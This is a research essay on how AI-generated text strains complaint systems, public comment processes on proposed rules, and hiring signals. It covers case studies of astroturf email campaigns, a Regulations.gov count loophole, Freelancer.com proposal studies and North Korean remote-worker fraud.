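Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, estimates that its workload has risen 70% in three years, partly because of AI, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely blame AI for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. The increase was smaller in Iowa, where the ombudsman opened 6,266 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up 9.6%, according to Kauffman's (2025) *Iowa ombudsman’s office handled 6,266 complaints last year*.

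Counting cases can also miss much of the extra work. Schmitz and colleagues classified 90% of their cases as involving more complex requests, 60% as involving more requests, and half as involving both. Some submissions to the German courts were more than 4,000 pages long. DataPal's *Surge in AI-assisted complaints putting extra strain on councils and schools* describes complaints that once fitted on a page and now fill 20 or more, with references to legislation and case law that may be wrong or irrelevant. Staff have to check those references before they can dismiss them, so a limit on length might help.

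### Easier to complain, harder to prioritise

Some of the extra demand comes from people who previously couldn't manage the paperwork. New America's *AI Risks Creating a ‘Demand Machine’ for Governments, Report Warns* describes AI as revealing needs that difficult procedures had hidden. The CFPB complaints offer some support for this. Shin and colleagues found that AI use initially spread fastest in areas where more people had limited English. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted text in areas with less formal education (19.9% against 17.4%), though they found much less in rural areas than in cities.

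AI also seems to help people win relief. Companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints that were probably AI-written and 39.9% of those that were probably human-written. People who use AI may differ in other ways, so Shin and colleagues also ran controlled experiments, which supported the idea that polishing a complaint with an LLM makes a favourable response more likely. This helps people with a strong case and weak English. It also means companies had been rewarding good writing, and the advantage of using AI will shrink once everyone's complaint is well written.

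Staff lose a rough guide to which complaints need attention. A long, carefully argued complaint used to suggest that the matter was serious enough for someone to spend days on it. Now a complaint about a missed bin collection can be as long and carefully argued as one about a wrongful eviction. If staff work through complaints in order of arrival, a family facing eviction may have to wait while they deal with missed bin collections.

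Success rates could help show which effect is larger at a particular office. If people previously put off by the forms win about as often as earlier complainants, the forms were keeping out good cases. If the success rate falls as volume rises, more of the new cases are weak. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances had improved in the German social courts. This test works best where a judge decides each case on its merits, and less well at the CFPB, where companies report their own outcomes.

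Governments under pressure can quickly make applying harder again, and in 14 of the 84 cases they had already added some obstacle. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. AI can't remove a fee, but a fee deters poor applicants more than rich ones or claims companies that expect to profit. In another 21 cases, public bodies introduced AI tools of their own, for example to sort comments or detect fake medical certificates.

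Offices can also ration their time without relying on how much effort or money a request takes. mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) notes that the ICO, Britain's information regulator, considers public benefit when deciding which freedom-of-information complaints to prioritise. The British Academy, which funds research, uses a partly random draw among applications that score above a cutoff. Publishing the answer to one request can save others from asking. A lottery is a reasonable way to choose between similar grant applications, but a terrible way to choose between benefit appeals when one claimant is about to lose their home. An office could instead ask claimants facing eviction for the date of their hearing and confirm it with the court.

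## Public comments on proposed rules

A comment on a proposed rule can affect everyone the rule covers, whereas a complaint usually concerns one person's case. US federal agencies make rules on matters such as tax, pollution and pensions, and the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires them to consult the public first. According to GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the agency publishes the proposal, gives people time to comment, and then issues a final rule that includes its response to the comments. Lawyers call this process notice and comment.

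The agency must consider every relevant point, although it doesn't have to change the rule in response. If it ignores a significant one, such as evidence that its cost estimate is wrong, a court can strike the rule down. It doesn't have to count supporters and opponents. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) notes that the act doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments at all.

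In principle, then, the process hardly depends on forgery being expensive. If a comment correctly identifies a mistake in a cost estimate, it doesn't matter whether an economist, a lobbyist or a chatbot wrote it. The author's identity matters more when a comment describes personal experience. For example, a farmer's comment that a rule would cost her $8,000 a year is worthless as evidence if she doesn't exist.

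In practice, people pay attention to the number of comments. When the Department of Labor received nearly 40,000 comments on a pensions rule, Axios put the figure in its headline, *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026), and added, "Yes, that is a lot." Members of a state or local board may be elected, which gives them good reason to care how many people object. People who look at the number this way are treating it as a signal of effort, and that depends on fake comments being expensive.

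### Fake comments before generative AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC's net neutrality proposals drew more than 20 million comments. That is more than the combined total in Marcum and Paine's data, which has 19.77 million comments from 62,432 rulemaking dockets (the public files for proposed rules) on Regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use for comments.

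Marcum and Paine attribute the FCC's total largely to a bot farm, an operation that submits comments automatically. Some of the bots used the names of dead people, and others used the identities of living people without their consent, according to Techdirt's *Fake Comments Are Plaguing Government Agencies And Nobody Much Seems To Care* (2018). This happened five years before ChatGPT and required only a list of names, some standard text, and a program to fill in a form that required no proof of identity.

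The Labor Department had a similar problem that year with comments on a rule about financial advisers' duties to their clients. The Wall Street Journal and a research firm contacted 345 people whose names were on the comments. Of the 50 who replied, 20 said they had not posted the comment, according to InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017).

So a fake comment was already very cheap, and the forgers ran little risk, although repeated wording could still give them away.

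### When every comment is different

Repetition also saves agencies a lot of reading. Campaign groups have long given their supporters a template to sign, which is legal, and an agency can treat the resulting comments as one argument with many signatures. Software can find the copies by measuring how much their wording overlaps.

One common method of grouping similar comments lists every run of three consecutive words in each comment, then divides the number of runs that two comments share by the number of distinct runs in the pair. A 200-word letter contains 198 runs. If a supporter changes one word in the middle, three runs change, so the original and the edited letter share 195 of 201 distinct runs, or 97%, and the software groups them together.

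An LLM can reword a whole letter. "This rule would raise costs for working families" and "Working families would pay more under this rule" make the same point but share no three-word sequence, so their overlap is zero.

Officials at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, described the same problem to GAO, saying that AI writes a different comment for each person even when they are making the same point. They had seen this in the 44,821 comments on a 2023 proposal about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Some commenters said they had used AI. Others complained that AI-written submissions had "spammed" the agency and would make their own concerns harder to hear.

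At three minutes each, 44,821 comments would take about 2,240 hours to read, more than a year's work for one person. If 40,000 of them were copies of ten letters, the agency could read each letter once and finish in about 240 hours. It can't do this when every comment is different. IRS officials said they must consider and address unique comments whether or not AI wrote them.

The IRS has software for finding duplicate comments but has used it on only about five proposed rules. Officials sometimes find it slower than reading the comments themselves, because they first have to upload the comments and set up accounts. It helped with the digital assets rule, so some of those comments must still have been close copies. In January 2026 the IRS could not tell which comments people had written with AI.

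GAO recommended in July 2026 that the IRS adopt a policy on mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, rejected the recommendation. It said its guidelines reflected extensive experience with mass comments and were deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

Treasury officials said that the volume of comments had not substantially delayed the digital assets rule or a clean hydrogen rule that drew 29,989 comments. They also said they had enough staff at the time, but a few more campaigns of that size at once could leave the department shorthanded.

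Newer software can compare the meaning of comments instead of their wording, so it could group the two sentences about working families. That would restore much of the saving. But it would also group comments from people who had reached the same opinion independently, so the agency still wouldn't know whether 5,000 similar comments came from 5,000 people or from one person with an LLM.

### The emails to the South Coast air district

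The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. The rules set a target for electric models to reach 90% of sales by 2036 and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The district estimated that they would save about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

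Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so they would have passed if two members had switched sides.

The emails came from a campaign run by Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant who hired the company CiviClick. The Los Angeles Times uncovered the details through public records, and Government Technology also published its investigation, as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules, but that doesn't prove the gas company paid for the emails.

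People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink, a consultant who sells campaigns and so has a reason to credit them, said that CiviClick's platform had made "the ultimate difference". But the rules might have failed even without the emails, because the board was under other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened legal action over any penalties on gas appliances, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the board meeting were worried about the cost.

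Staff noticed that one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. They also noticed that several messages came from the same CiviClick address under different names. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, since campaign software often sends messages on behalf of real supporters.

The district contacted 172 of the people named on the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

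CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had earlier described the campaign as "grueling work" that involved contacting more than half a million people from the company's database. If each email came from a different person, about one in 25 of those contacted took part. Clevinger denied to both the Los Angeles Times and Takemura that the campaign used AI, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The company advertises itself as an AI-powered platform. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was highly skeptical of the denial. The district examined language patterns and metadata but did not reach a definite conclusion about whether AI was used, according to Planning Magazine.

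### Why five replies cannot give a fraud rate

Five people are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. Three denials out of five is 60%, or 12,000 emails, but even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%.

The people who replied probably weren't a random sample. Someone who finds out that a stranger has used their name has a good reason to reply, while someone who did send the email may see nothing to add, which would make the share of fakes look too high. But a forger who invented a person may have given an address that nobody reads, which would make the share look too low.

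The table shows how much of each group could have been fake, assuming the replies are true. The lowest figure assumes that everyone who didn't reply had really sent a comment, and the highest assumes that none of them had. These figures depend far more on the people who didn't reply than on the five who did. The last row is an invented example.

| Check | Contacted | Replied | Denied writing | Lowest share of fakes | Highest share of fakes |
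|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast, 2025 emails | 172 | 5 | 3 | 2% | 99% |
| Labor Department, 2017 | 345 | 50 | 20 | 6% | 91% |
| Invented example | 200 | 160 | 16 | 8% | 28% |

Emailing another 2,000 people would not help much if 97% of them ignored the email. The district would learn more by choosing 200 senders at random and phoning them until most had answered.

The three denials are still serious. These people may have clicked a button on a website and forgotten, but if they remember correctly, the district received messages in their names that they had not approved. Takemura reports a similar case in North Carolina, where two county commissioners replied to emails from a CiviClick campaign for a gas pipeline and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

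The district's own inquiry depended on voluntary replies to an email. An investigator with the power to demand CiviClick's records could check whether and how each person had agreed to take part. California lawmakers asked for an investigation in March 2026, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

### Stolen names, hidden sponsors and machine-written text

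Astroturfing is an organised campaign made to look like spontaneous public opinion. Reports about it often mix up three complaints: that someone used a person's name without permission, that the campaign hid who was paying for it, and that a machine wrote the text.

Using somebody's name without permission is wrong even if a human wrote every word, because it attributes to that person an opinion they didn't express and makes the public record false. Hiding the sponsor is different, because the people who signed may sincerely agree with the message, though a board might still want to know that a gas company had paid to find them. There may be nothing wrong with machine-written text, since an LLM can help people with limited English comment, just as it helps them complain.

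The San Francisco Bay Area's air regulator also received emails opposing its rules in 2025, from a campaign run through Speak4, another company that advertises AI tools. Ten people named as senders told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not sent the emails, according to Takemura. In CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign* (2026), a Sierra Club organiser blamed industry-backed campaigns that use real people's identities. Nobody has established whether AI wrote the emails.

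A larger case involves a Labor Department rule that would make it easier for 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer, to invest in private equity. Bloomberg examined about 12,000 comments supporting the rule and published its findings in August 2026. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* describes a comment filed in May in the name of a woman who had died the previous December. Her son told Bloomberg, "That's not my mom." Another comment carried the name of a woman who had died in 2024.

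Bloomberg tried to contact dozens of the people named, and in five cases the person or their relatives said the person had not submitted the comment. It also asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations that supported the rule, and none said they knew who was behind the campaign, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). The fraud rate cannot be estimated from these five denials, for the same reason as at South Coast.

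The 12,000 comments used five templates, identical down to the punctuation, so an LLM was not needed to produce them. The repetition also helped Bloomberg identify them. An LLM could have made each comment different, but it would not have hidden the other clues. The comments gave no city, state or email address, while nearly all of the 30,000 opposing comments included them. The 12,000 also arrived in almost equal numbers each day from 29 April to 5 May and then stopped.

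The campaign had affected how the press described public opinion before Bloomberg's investigation. In June, Axios reported that thousands of the comments in favour mentioned the "democratization" of private investments. One of the campaign's five templates praised "democratizing" access to these investments, so at least some of those comments probably came from a single author.

| Case | Name used without permission | Who paid | Who wrote the text |
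|---|---|---|---|
| South Coast | Three people said so | Klink has not said | CiviClick denies using AI |
| Bay Area | Ten people said so | Campaigners blame industry | Not established |
| 401(k) rule | Five cases | Unknown | Five fixed templates |
| IRS digital assets rule | GAO reports none | GAO doesn't say | Some commenters said they used AI |

In these four cases, the only people confirmed to have used AI disclosed it. The complaints about stolen names involve campaigns where nobody has proved that AI was used. A rule against AI-written comments could therefore punish honest people and miss most of the known abuse.

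### A count that anyone could inflate

Until September 2026, one person could make a proposed rule look controversial on Regulations.gov without forging any comments. The website let people attach a file to a comment and asked whether the file contained comments from more than one person. Anyone who answered yes could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the docket's public total.

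Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing the loophole on a docket of the federal Bureau of Land Management. The docket's comment count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Forging the extra million took one form and a few seconds.

The question had a legitimate purpose because a group might post 5,000 signed letters as one file. But journalists treated the total as a measure of public interest. Several reported that about 500,000 people had commented on a proposal to change how the government awards grants, but the docket contained 164,654 published comments.

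| Docket | Comments "received" | Comments published |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 |
| Maintenance order for one aircraft model | 656,575 | 4 |
| Copyright royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency water rule, after the fix | 121,798 | 2,095 |

Marcum and Haddad couldn't prove that anyone had inflated the aircraft total, but they couldn't think of another explanation. A gap alone doesn't prove inflation, as the last row shows. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, so the number it publishes can be far below the number it received. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, most of the totals were close to the number published, so large discrepancies seem uncommon.

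The General Services Administration, which runs the website, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and rewrote the description of the total six days later. It did not correct the old figures. Anyone who uses them to study how AI has affected public comments could mistake a number someone typed for a large volume of machine-written text.

The number of published comments was rising long before LLMs. Marcum and Paine calculated an average of 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Some of the rise occurred because agencies were still moving onto the comment website in the early years. The rest came mostly from a few dockets that attracted very large campaigns.

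### H.R. 9643 and checks on senders

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026) would require federal agencies to verify, as far as possible, that a human being submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, and could publish one example with the number of similar submissions instead of every copy. Each agency would need a policy on computer-generated and mass comments within a year.

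Labelling mass comments would make the totals easier to interpret. The bill defines them as organised submissions of "identical, or substantively identical" comments, which could cover 5,000 LLM-written versions of one letter. However, it is difficult to show that somebody organised them. An agency that relies on similar meaning alone may mislabel comments from people who independently agree with each other.

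A check for human submitters would let through a worker paid to paste in comments under stolen names, and it might block a disabled person who asked an AI agent to submit their own opinion. The bill doesn't require a check that the name belongs to the person submitting the comment, or require campaigns to disclose who paid for them. It contains no penalties, so it wouldn't increase the risk for forgers. Bloomberg found that people behind fake comment campaigns rarely face punishment.

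An agency could instead email each commenter a link and count the comment only after they click it. This would stop a forger from using a real person's email address without access to their inbox, but the forger could still create new addresses in real people's names unless the agency also checked identities. The South Coast district is considering human verification for every submission and a secure website for comments.

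People are much more likely to confirm a comment while they are still at the screen than in reply to a later inquiry. If South Coast had discarded every email whose supposed sender didn't answer its later inquiry, it would have lost 167 of the 172 it checked, including any genuine ones. But every extra step at submission also deters some real commenters. Regulations.gov also accepts anonymous comments, which matters to someone who wants to criticise a rule that benefits their employer. A personhood credential might eventually prove that a commenter is a real, distinct person without revealing who they are.

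### Weighing arguments instead of numbers

Federal agencies can avoid much of the problem by responding to the arguments in the comments, as the law already requires. A thousand fake comments that repeat one argument then have no more influence than a single comment. The agency still has to find each distinct argument, but it can ignore how many comments repeat it.

A board that decides how much cost to impose on households may reasonably want to know what those households think. The number of comments was a poor guide to that even when the comments were genuine. If 20,000 different residents had written to the South Coast district, they would have been about one in 850 of the people it serves, and people who write in tend to have stronger opinions than people who don't. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would cost money, but it would estimate the share opposed to within about 3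 percentage points, and a consultant couldn't change the result by sending more emails.

Agencies could use an LLM to read tens of thousands of comments quickly, group those that make the same point, and pick out unusual ones for staff to read. Some IRS offices have discussed building such a tool, but the agency's lawyers told GAO that they would first need to assess whether it met the requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act.

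One concern about using AI to review comments is that it might miss something. Suppose the comments on a rule raise 400 different points, and an AI tool has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. It would miss four on average, and would have less than a 2% chance of catching them all. Most of the missed points would be unimportant. But if one was significant and the final rule didn't answer it, an opponent could use the omission to challenge the rule in court. GAO heard concerns that some people already comment mainly to prepare for a lawsuit, and those people would have a strong reason to look for omissions.

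Staff also miss points, especially after reading several thousand similar letters, so the agency should compare the software's error rate with theirs. It could test both on an old docket where it already knows the significant points. It could also have staff read every comment the software couldn't group and a random sample from each group, and keep a record of what they checked. This would take longer than accepting the software's summary, but far less time than reading every comment.

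GAO used an LLM to summarise the public's suggestions about which tax rules the government should work on, and noted that a different approach might have found other themes. Missing a theme is a minor limitation in an audit report, but an agency has to answer significant points even if its summary leaves them out. In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, asked the public how agencies should process comments. Its previous recommendations on mass and computer-generated comments date from 2021, before most people had access to an LLM.

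## Job applications, interviews and reference calls

An employer reads a job application mainly to learn about the person who sent it, whereas a federal agency can answer the argument in a comment without caring who wrote it. Employers took a cover letter tailored to the job as evidence that the applicant wanted the work, because tailoring it took effort.

### What a proposal was worth on Freelancer.com

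*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measures how much employers relied on this evidence before and after LLMs. It uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added its own tool, which writes a proposal in one click, and employers can't see who used it.

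The researchers had an LLM mark each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. The job-specific marks counted double, and the researchers scaled the total to a maximum of 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got zero on all five job-specific questions. A letter sent to every employer would therefore score 5.1 if it got full marks on the four general questions, which was about the average score before ChatGPT.

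The study measured effort by using click records to time how long each worker took between opening the job post and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was 88 seconds, and half of the applicants took 42 seconds or less. The records gave no usable time for about 30% of applications.

Finally, they estimated how much employers would pay for a tailored proposal by comparing winning and losing applications, controlling for price, reputation, country and time of arrival. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as a bid $25.67 lower. That was a large premium for a minute or two of writing, since the average winning bid was about $113.

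Employers had good reason to value high-scoring proposals. When the same worker spent longer on an application, the proposal tended to score higher, so it gave employers a rough idea of how long the worker had spent, which they couldn't see. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, by about 3.5 percentage points for each doubling of the time.

### What changed after ChatGPT

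| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | about zero |

Proposals written with the site's own tool scored 11.9 on average. Among these, the ones that took longer to write scored lower, perhaps because workers who edited the draft replaced some of the text that scored well. Effort still predicted success almost as well as before, but employers could no longer see it.

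The proposals' scores varied more than before, partly because only some applicants used AI, but the differences were no longer much help in predicting who would do the job well. The number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers had more to read.

The five-star results cover only people who got the job, and an employer who hired someone with a poor proposal may have had another reason to trust them. That would make tailoring look less useful than it was in both periods. The researchers also couldn't see who used ChatGPT outside the site, so they couldn't tell how much each tool contributed to the fall.

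Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study the launch of the same tool. They measured tailoring by how closely a cover letter's wording matched the job post. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from access to the tool, which narrowed the gap between applicants. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52%, and the fall was larger among experienced employers. The correlation between callbacks and a worker's reputation on the site rose by 22%.

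Most workers who used the tool sent its draft with little or no editing. A given worker was more likely to get an offer from the applications they spent longer editing. Editing may have improved the letter in ways that neither measure of tailoring captures, or people may have spent longer on jobs that suited them.

### If writing told employers nothing

To estimate who loses when proposals stop being informative, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. As in Spence's model, effort costs able workers less. Each worker chooses a price and an amount of effort, and effort e costs a worker of ability a

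cost = e² / (2 × exp(a))

so every extra minute costs more than the last, but an able worker pays less for it. The proposal reflects that effort plus some luck.

The model estimates workers' ability from their behavior. If two workers have the same amount to gain from trying harder and one spends longer on the proposal, the model treats effort as easier for that worker and so rates them as more able. It uses bids in a similar way to estimate the lowest pay each worker would accept.

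On these estimates, employers valued one standard deviation of ability at about $52. Reputation, country and time of arrival explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers tended to need slightly higher pay (a correlation of 0.19).

The researchers then simulated the same market with writing that took no effort and gave employers no information. Employers had to choose workers based on price and the facts in their profiles.

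| Workers | Change in how often employers hired them |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Most able fifth, needing the highest pay | −24.1% |
| Most able fifth, needing the lowest pay | −14.9% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Least able fifth, needing the highest pay | +38.6% |
| Least able fifth, needing the lowest pay | +13.8% |

The average winning bid fell by 5%, from $108.02 to $102.68, and the share of jobs filled fell from 40.9% to 40.2%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even counting the effort they saved on writing. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker workers.

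Suppose one programmer would produce work worth $200 and bids $130, while another would produce work worth $120 and bids $90. An employer who can tell them apart hires the first and comes out $70 ahead. Without that information, the employer values each at the average, $160, and hires the second because the bid is lower. If the better programmer had also bid less, the employer could have chosen correctly on price alone.

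The simulation assumes that LLMs change only how much effort proposals take and what employers can infer from them. The jobs stay the same, the same people apply, and employers don't start interviewing more carefully, so the results aren't a forecast. The model also leaves out the future value of a good review, which is probably why it estimates that more than a quarter of workers would pay to get a job. And because it defines ability by how easily someone can make an effort, it was always likely to show able workers losing when employers could no longer see effort, so the useful result is the size of the loss.

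Some information also survived in practice. In 2024 employers still valued tailoring at $14.85, although it no longer predicted a five-star job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion after the tool's launch, whereas wages fall by 5% in the simulation. Their data end five months after the launch, and the tool wrote only 16.8% of the letters sent in that period, so the change they observed was recent and partial. They also had no measure of ability like the model's, so abler workers could have lost jobs to others without changing the totals.

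### When AI makes a pitch more informative

Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argue that the effect depends on whom AI helps most. In their model the quality of a pitch is the sum of four things:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + luck

Everyone chooses the same effort, so pitches differ only in the other three components. The evaluator wants to measure expertise but sees only the total. If AI improved every pitch by the same amount, the evaluator could subtract that amount and lose no information. But AI helps some people more than others, and the evaluator doesn't know whom.

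The table shows the paper's example, in which expertise and luck each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. The covariance measures how much the boost rises with expertise.

| Who gets the most help from AI | Covariance | Share of the variation in expertise that a pitch reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 50% |
| Non-experts, slightly | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither group | 0 | 25% |
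| Experts, by a lot | 1 | 67% |

With these figures, AI makes pitches more informative once the covariance is above about 0.62. The extra benefit experts get from AI, compared with other people, has to be large enough to outweigh the added uncertainty about how much help each person got.

In the 2023 experiments, 343 people wrote pitches, either for a job in data science or management consulting or for a new business in retail or education. Each person wrote one pitch in a field they had worked in and one in a field they hadn't. They first wrote unaided, then were allowed to improve the pitch using ChatGPT. Another 801 people, with experience of hiring or investing in those fields, estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. They knew which pitches had involved ChatGPT.

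ChatGPT raised the average rating of a pitch from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5 and made the ratings more alike. Evaluators put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% with or without AI, but with AI they were worse at telling which writers were experts. The researchers put the increase in errors at 4% to 9%. With AI, evaluators also said they would pay about $2 more for further evidence, such as a background check, on top of roughly $37.

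Evaluators could tell very little from these pitches even without ChatGPT. Half of the writers were experts, so answering "50%" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25. The evaluators averaged 0.30 for pitches written without ChatGPT and 0.31 for those written with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The percentage change in the errors and the evaluators' own uncertainty gave clearer results. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of the improvement may have come from redrafting.

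For writers from countries where English isn't the main language, ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate on one of the two measures, and experts gained more from it than non-experts. The proposed explanation is that people who have worked in education for years know the English terms for its software and problems, even if their general English is weak, and can use them to direct ChatGPT better than people with weak English and no experience can. This fits the model, but the model also predicted that AI would improve these writers' pitches more than other people's, and it improved them less. A newer AI model that needs less direction might reduce the experts' advantage.

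Both studies found that AI made writing less informative on average. The loss looks much larger on Freelancer.com, probably because a proposal there showed mainly that someone had spent a minute or two tailoring it to the job, and a single click now produces a better one. A pitch can also contain knowledge, and a person who has that knowledge may get more out of ChatGPT than a person who doesn't. The experiment also told evaluators when AI was involved, which Freelancer.com does not.

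Galdin and Silbert suggest another condition, that workers can easily find jobs. They then have less reason to exaggerate and more reason to say which jobs they would like, and an LLM can help them say it clearly. With 63 applicants for one job, almost everyone has a reason to look as good as possible.

### Who is on the other end of the interview

An employer who interviews an applicant by video assumes that the person on the screen is the one who will do the job. Applicants could always ask a more skilled friend to stand in for them, but a colleague might notice when a different person turned up for work. Software that alters a face during a live call reduces that risk by making the stand-in look like the applicant. It can also make an applicant look like the photograph on a stolen driving licence. A chatbot that suggests answers during the call may make the stand-in unnecessary.

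How often applicants do this is unclear. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Nisos infiltrated a North Korean group that used AI in its interviews. Court cases against people who helped similar groups show that much of the fraud happens outside the interview.

North Korea sends skilled programmers abroad to work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, and their pay helps fund its government. In April 2026 a US court sentenced Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months for helping these workers. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the Wangs' group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies between 2021 and October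 2024, and brought in more than $5 million.

Each employer mailed a laptop to what it thought was its new employee's home. The address was that of a helper in the United States, who kept the laptop running and connected it to equipment that let the real worker control it from overseas. Investigators call such a house a laptop farm. Kejia Wang supervised at least five helpers, who together kept hundreds of computers.

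Matthew Knoot ran a smaller laptop farm in Nashville, where companies sent computers addressed to "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the group had stolen. Erick Prince supplied "certified" IT workers through his own company, knowing they were abroad. Each got 18 months in prison (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, May 2026). Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities that workers used at 40 companies, got five years (Justice Department, *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*).

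Neither account of the laptop farms mentions AI as a way of getting the jobs, and Prince's scheme began in June 2020, long before ChatGPT. Much of what the groups paid for was physical or came from other criminals. AI can write the application and help with the interview, but somebody still has to set up the laptop. The Wangs and their four fellow helpers received nearly $700,000, about 14% of what the scheme brought in. Knoot received $15,100, about 6% of the pay that passed through his laptop farm.

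The income easily covers these costs. US officials say one of these workers can earn up to $300,000 a year. Most of those punished are helpers, because the workers are out of reach. Eight other people charged in the Wang case were still at large in April.

The prosecutions have not ended the fraud. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced a new operation against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026). InternetUA's *США викрили мережу фіктивних IT-працівників КНДР, які проникали в американські компанії* (2026) reports that investigators searched more than 40 homes in Texas and that the department charged 14 people. The security firm Huntress says the workers are also applying for jobs in healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes*.

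A harder skills test might not have stopped these workers, since companies kept paying many of them for programming. The employers were wrong about the workers' identities and locations, which a programming test doesn't check.

### Reference calls

An employer who phones a former manager is asking a named person to risk some of their reputation. A manager who praises a hopeless worker may lose the caller's trust, which matters in a small industry. The call is useful only if the person who answers really is the manager.

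Reference calls were always easy to fake. The applicant gave the employer the number of a friend who was willing to pretend to be the applicant's manager. This took a few minutes of preparation, and it worked because the employer had never heard the real manager speak.

For the same reason, voice cloning helps less with a fake reference than with a call from a supposed relative. Copying the manager's voice helps only if the employer knows it. Software that just changes a voice could be more useful, since an applicant with no willing friends could play all three referees. Cloning becomes a serious threat in industries where managers know each other, which is where references used to be most reliable.

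An applicant can also invent an employer. The Wangs set up companies with names such as Hopana Tech and Independent Lab to make the overseas workers appear connected to real US businesses, but the companies had no staff and did no work. In June 2025 the Justice Department said it had seized 21 fraudulent websites in its actions against North Korean schemes. Such companies existed before generative AI, which now makes it cheaper to fill a website with staff profiles and project descriptions.

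There is little evidence that AI has changed reference fraud. The Justice Department's accounts of the Wang, Knoot and Prince cases describe fake companies and stolen identities, but no cloned voices or fake reference calls. Employers would also rarely notice a successful fake.

Employers can find the former company's main number themselves, call it and ask for the manager. This exposes a friend posing as the manager on their own phone, but not an invented company, which can have its own number and someone to answer it. To guard against invented companies, employers need evidence that the company did business, such as official accounts or a customer they can contact.

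### Tests, visits, records and referrals

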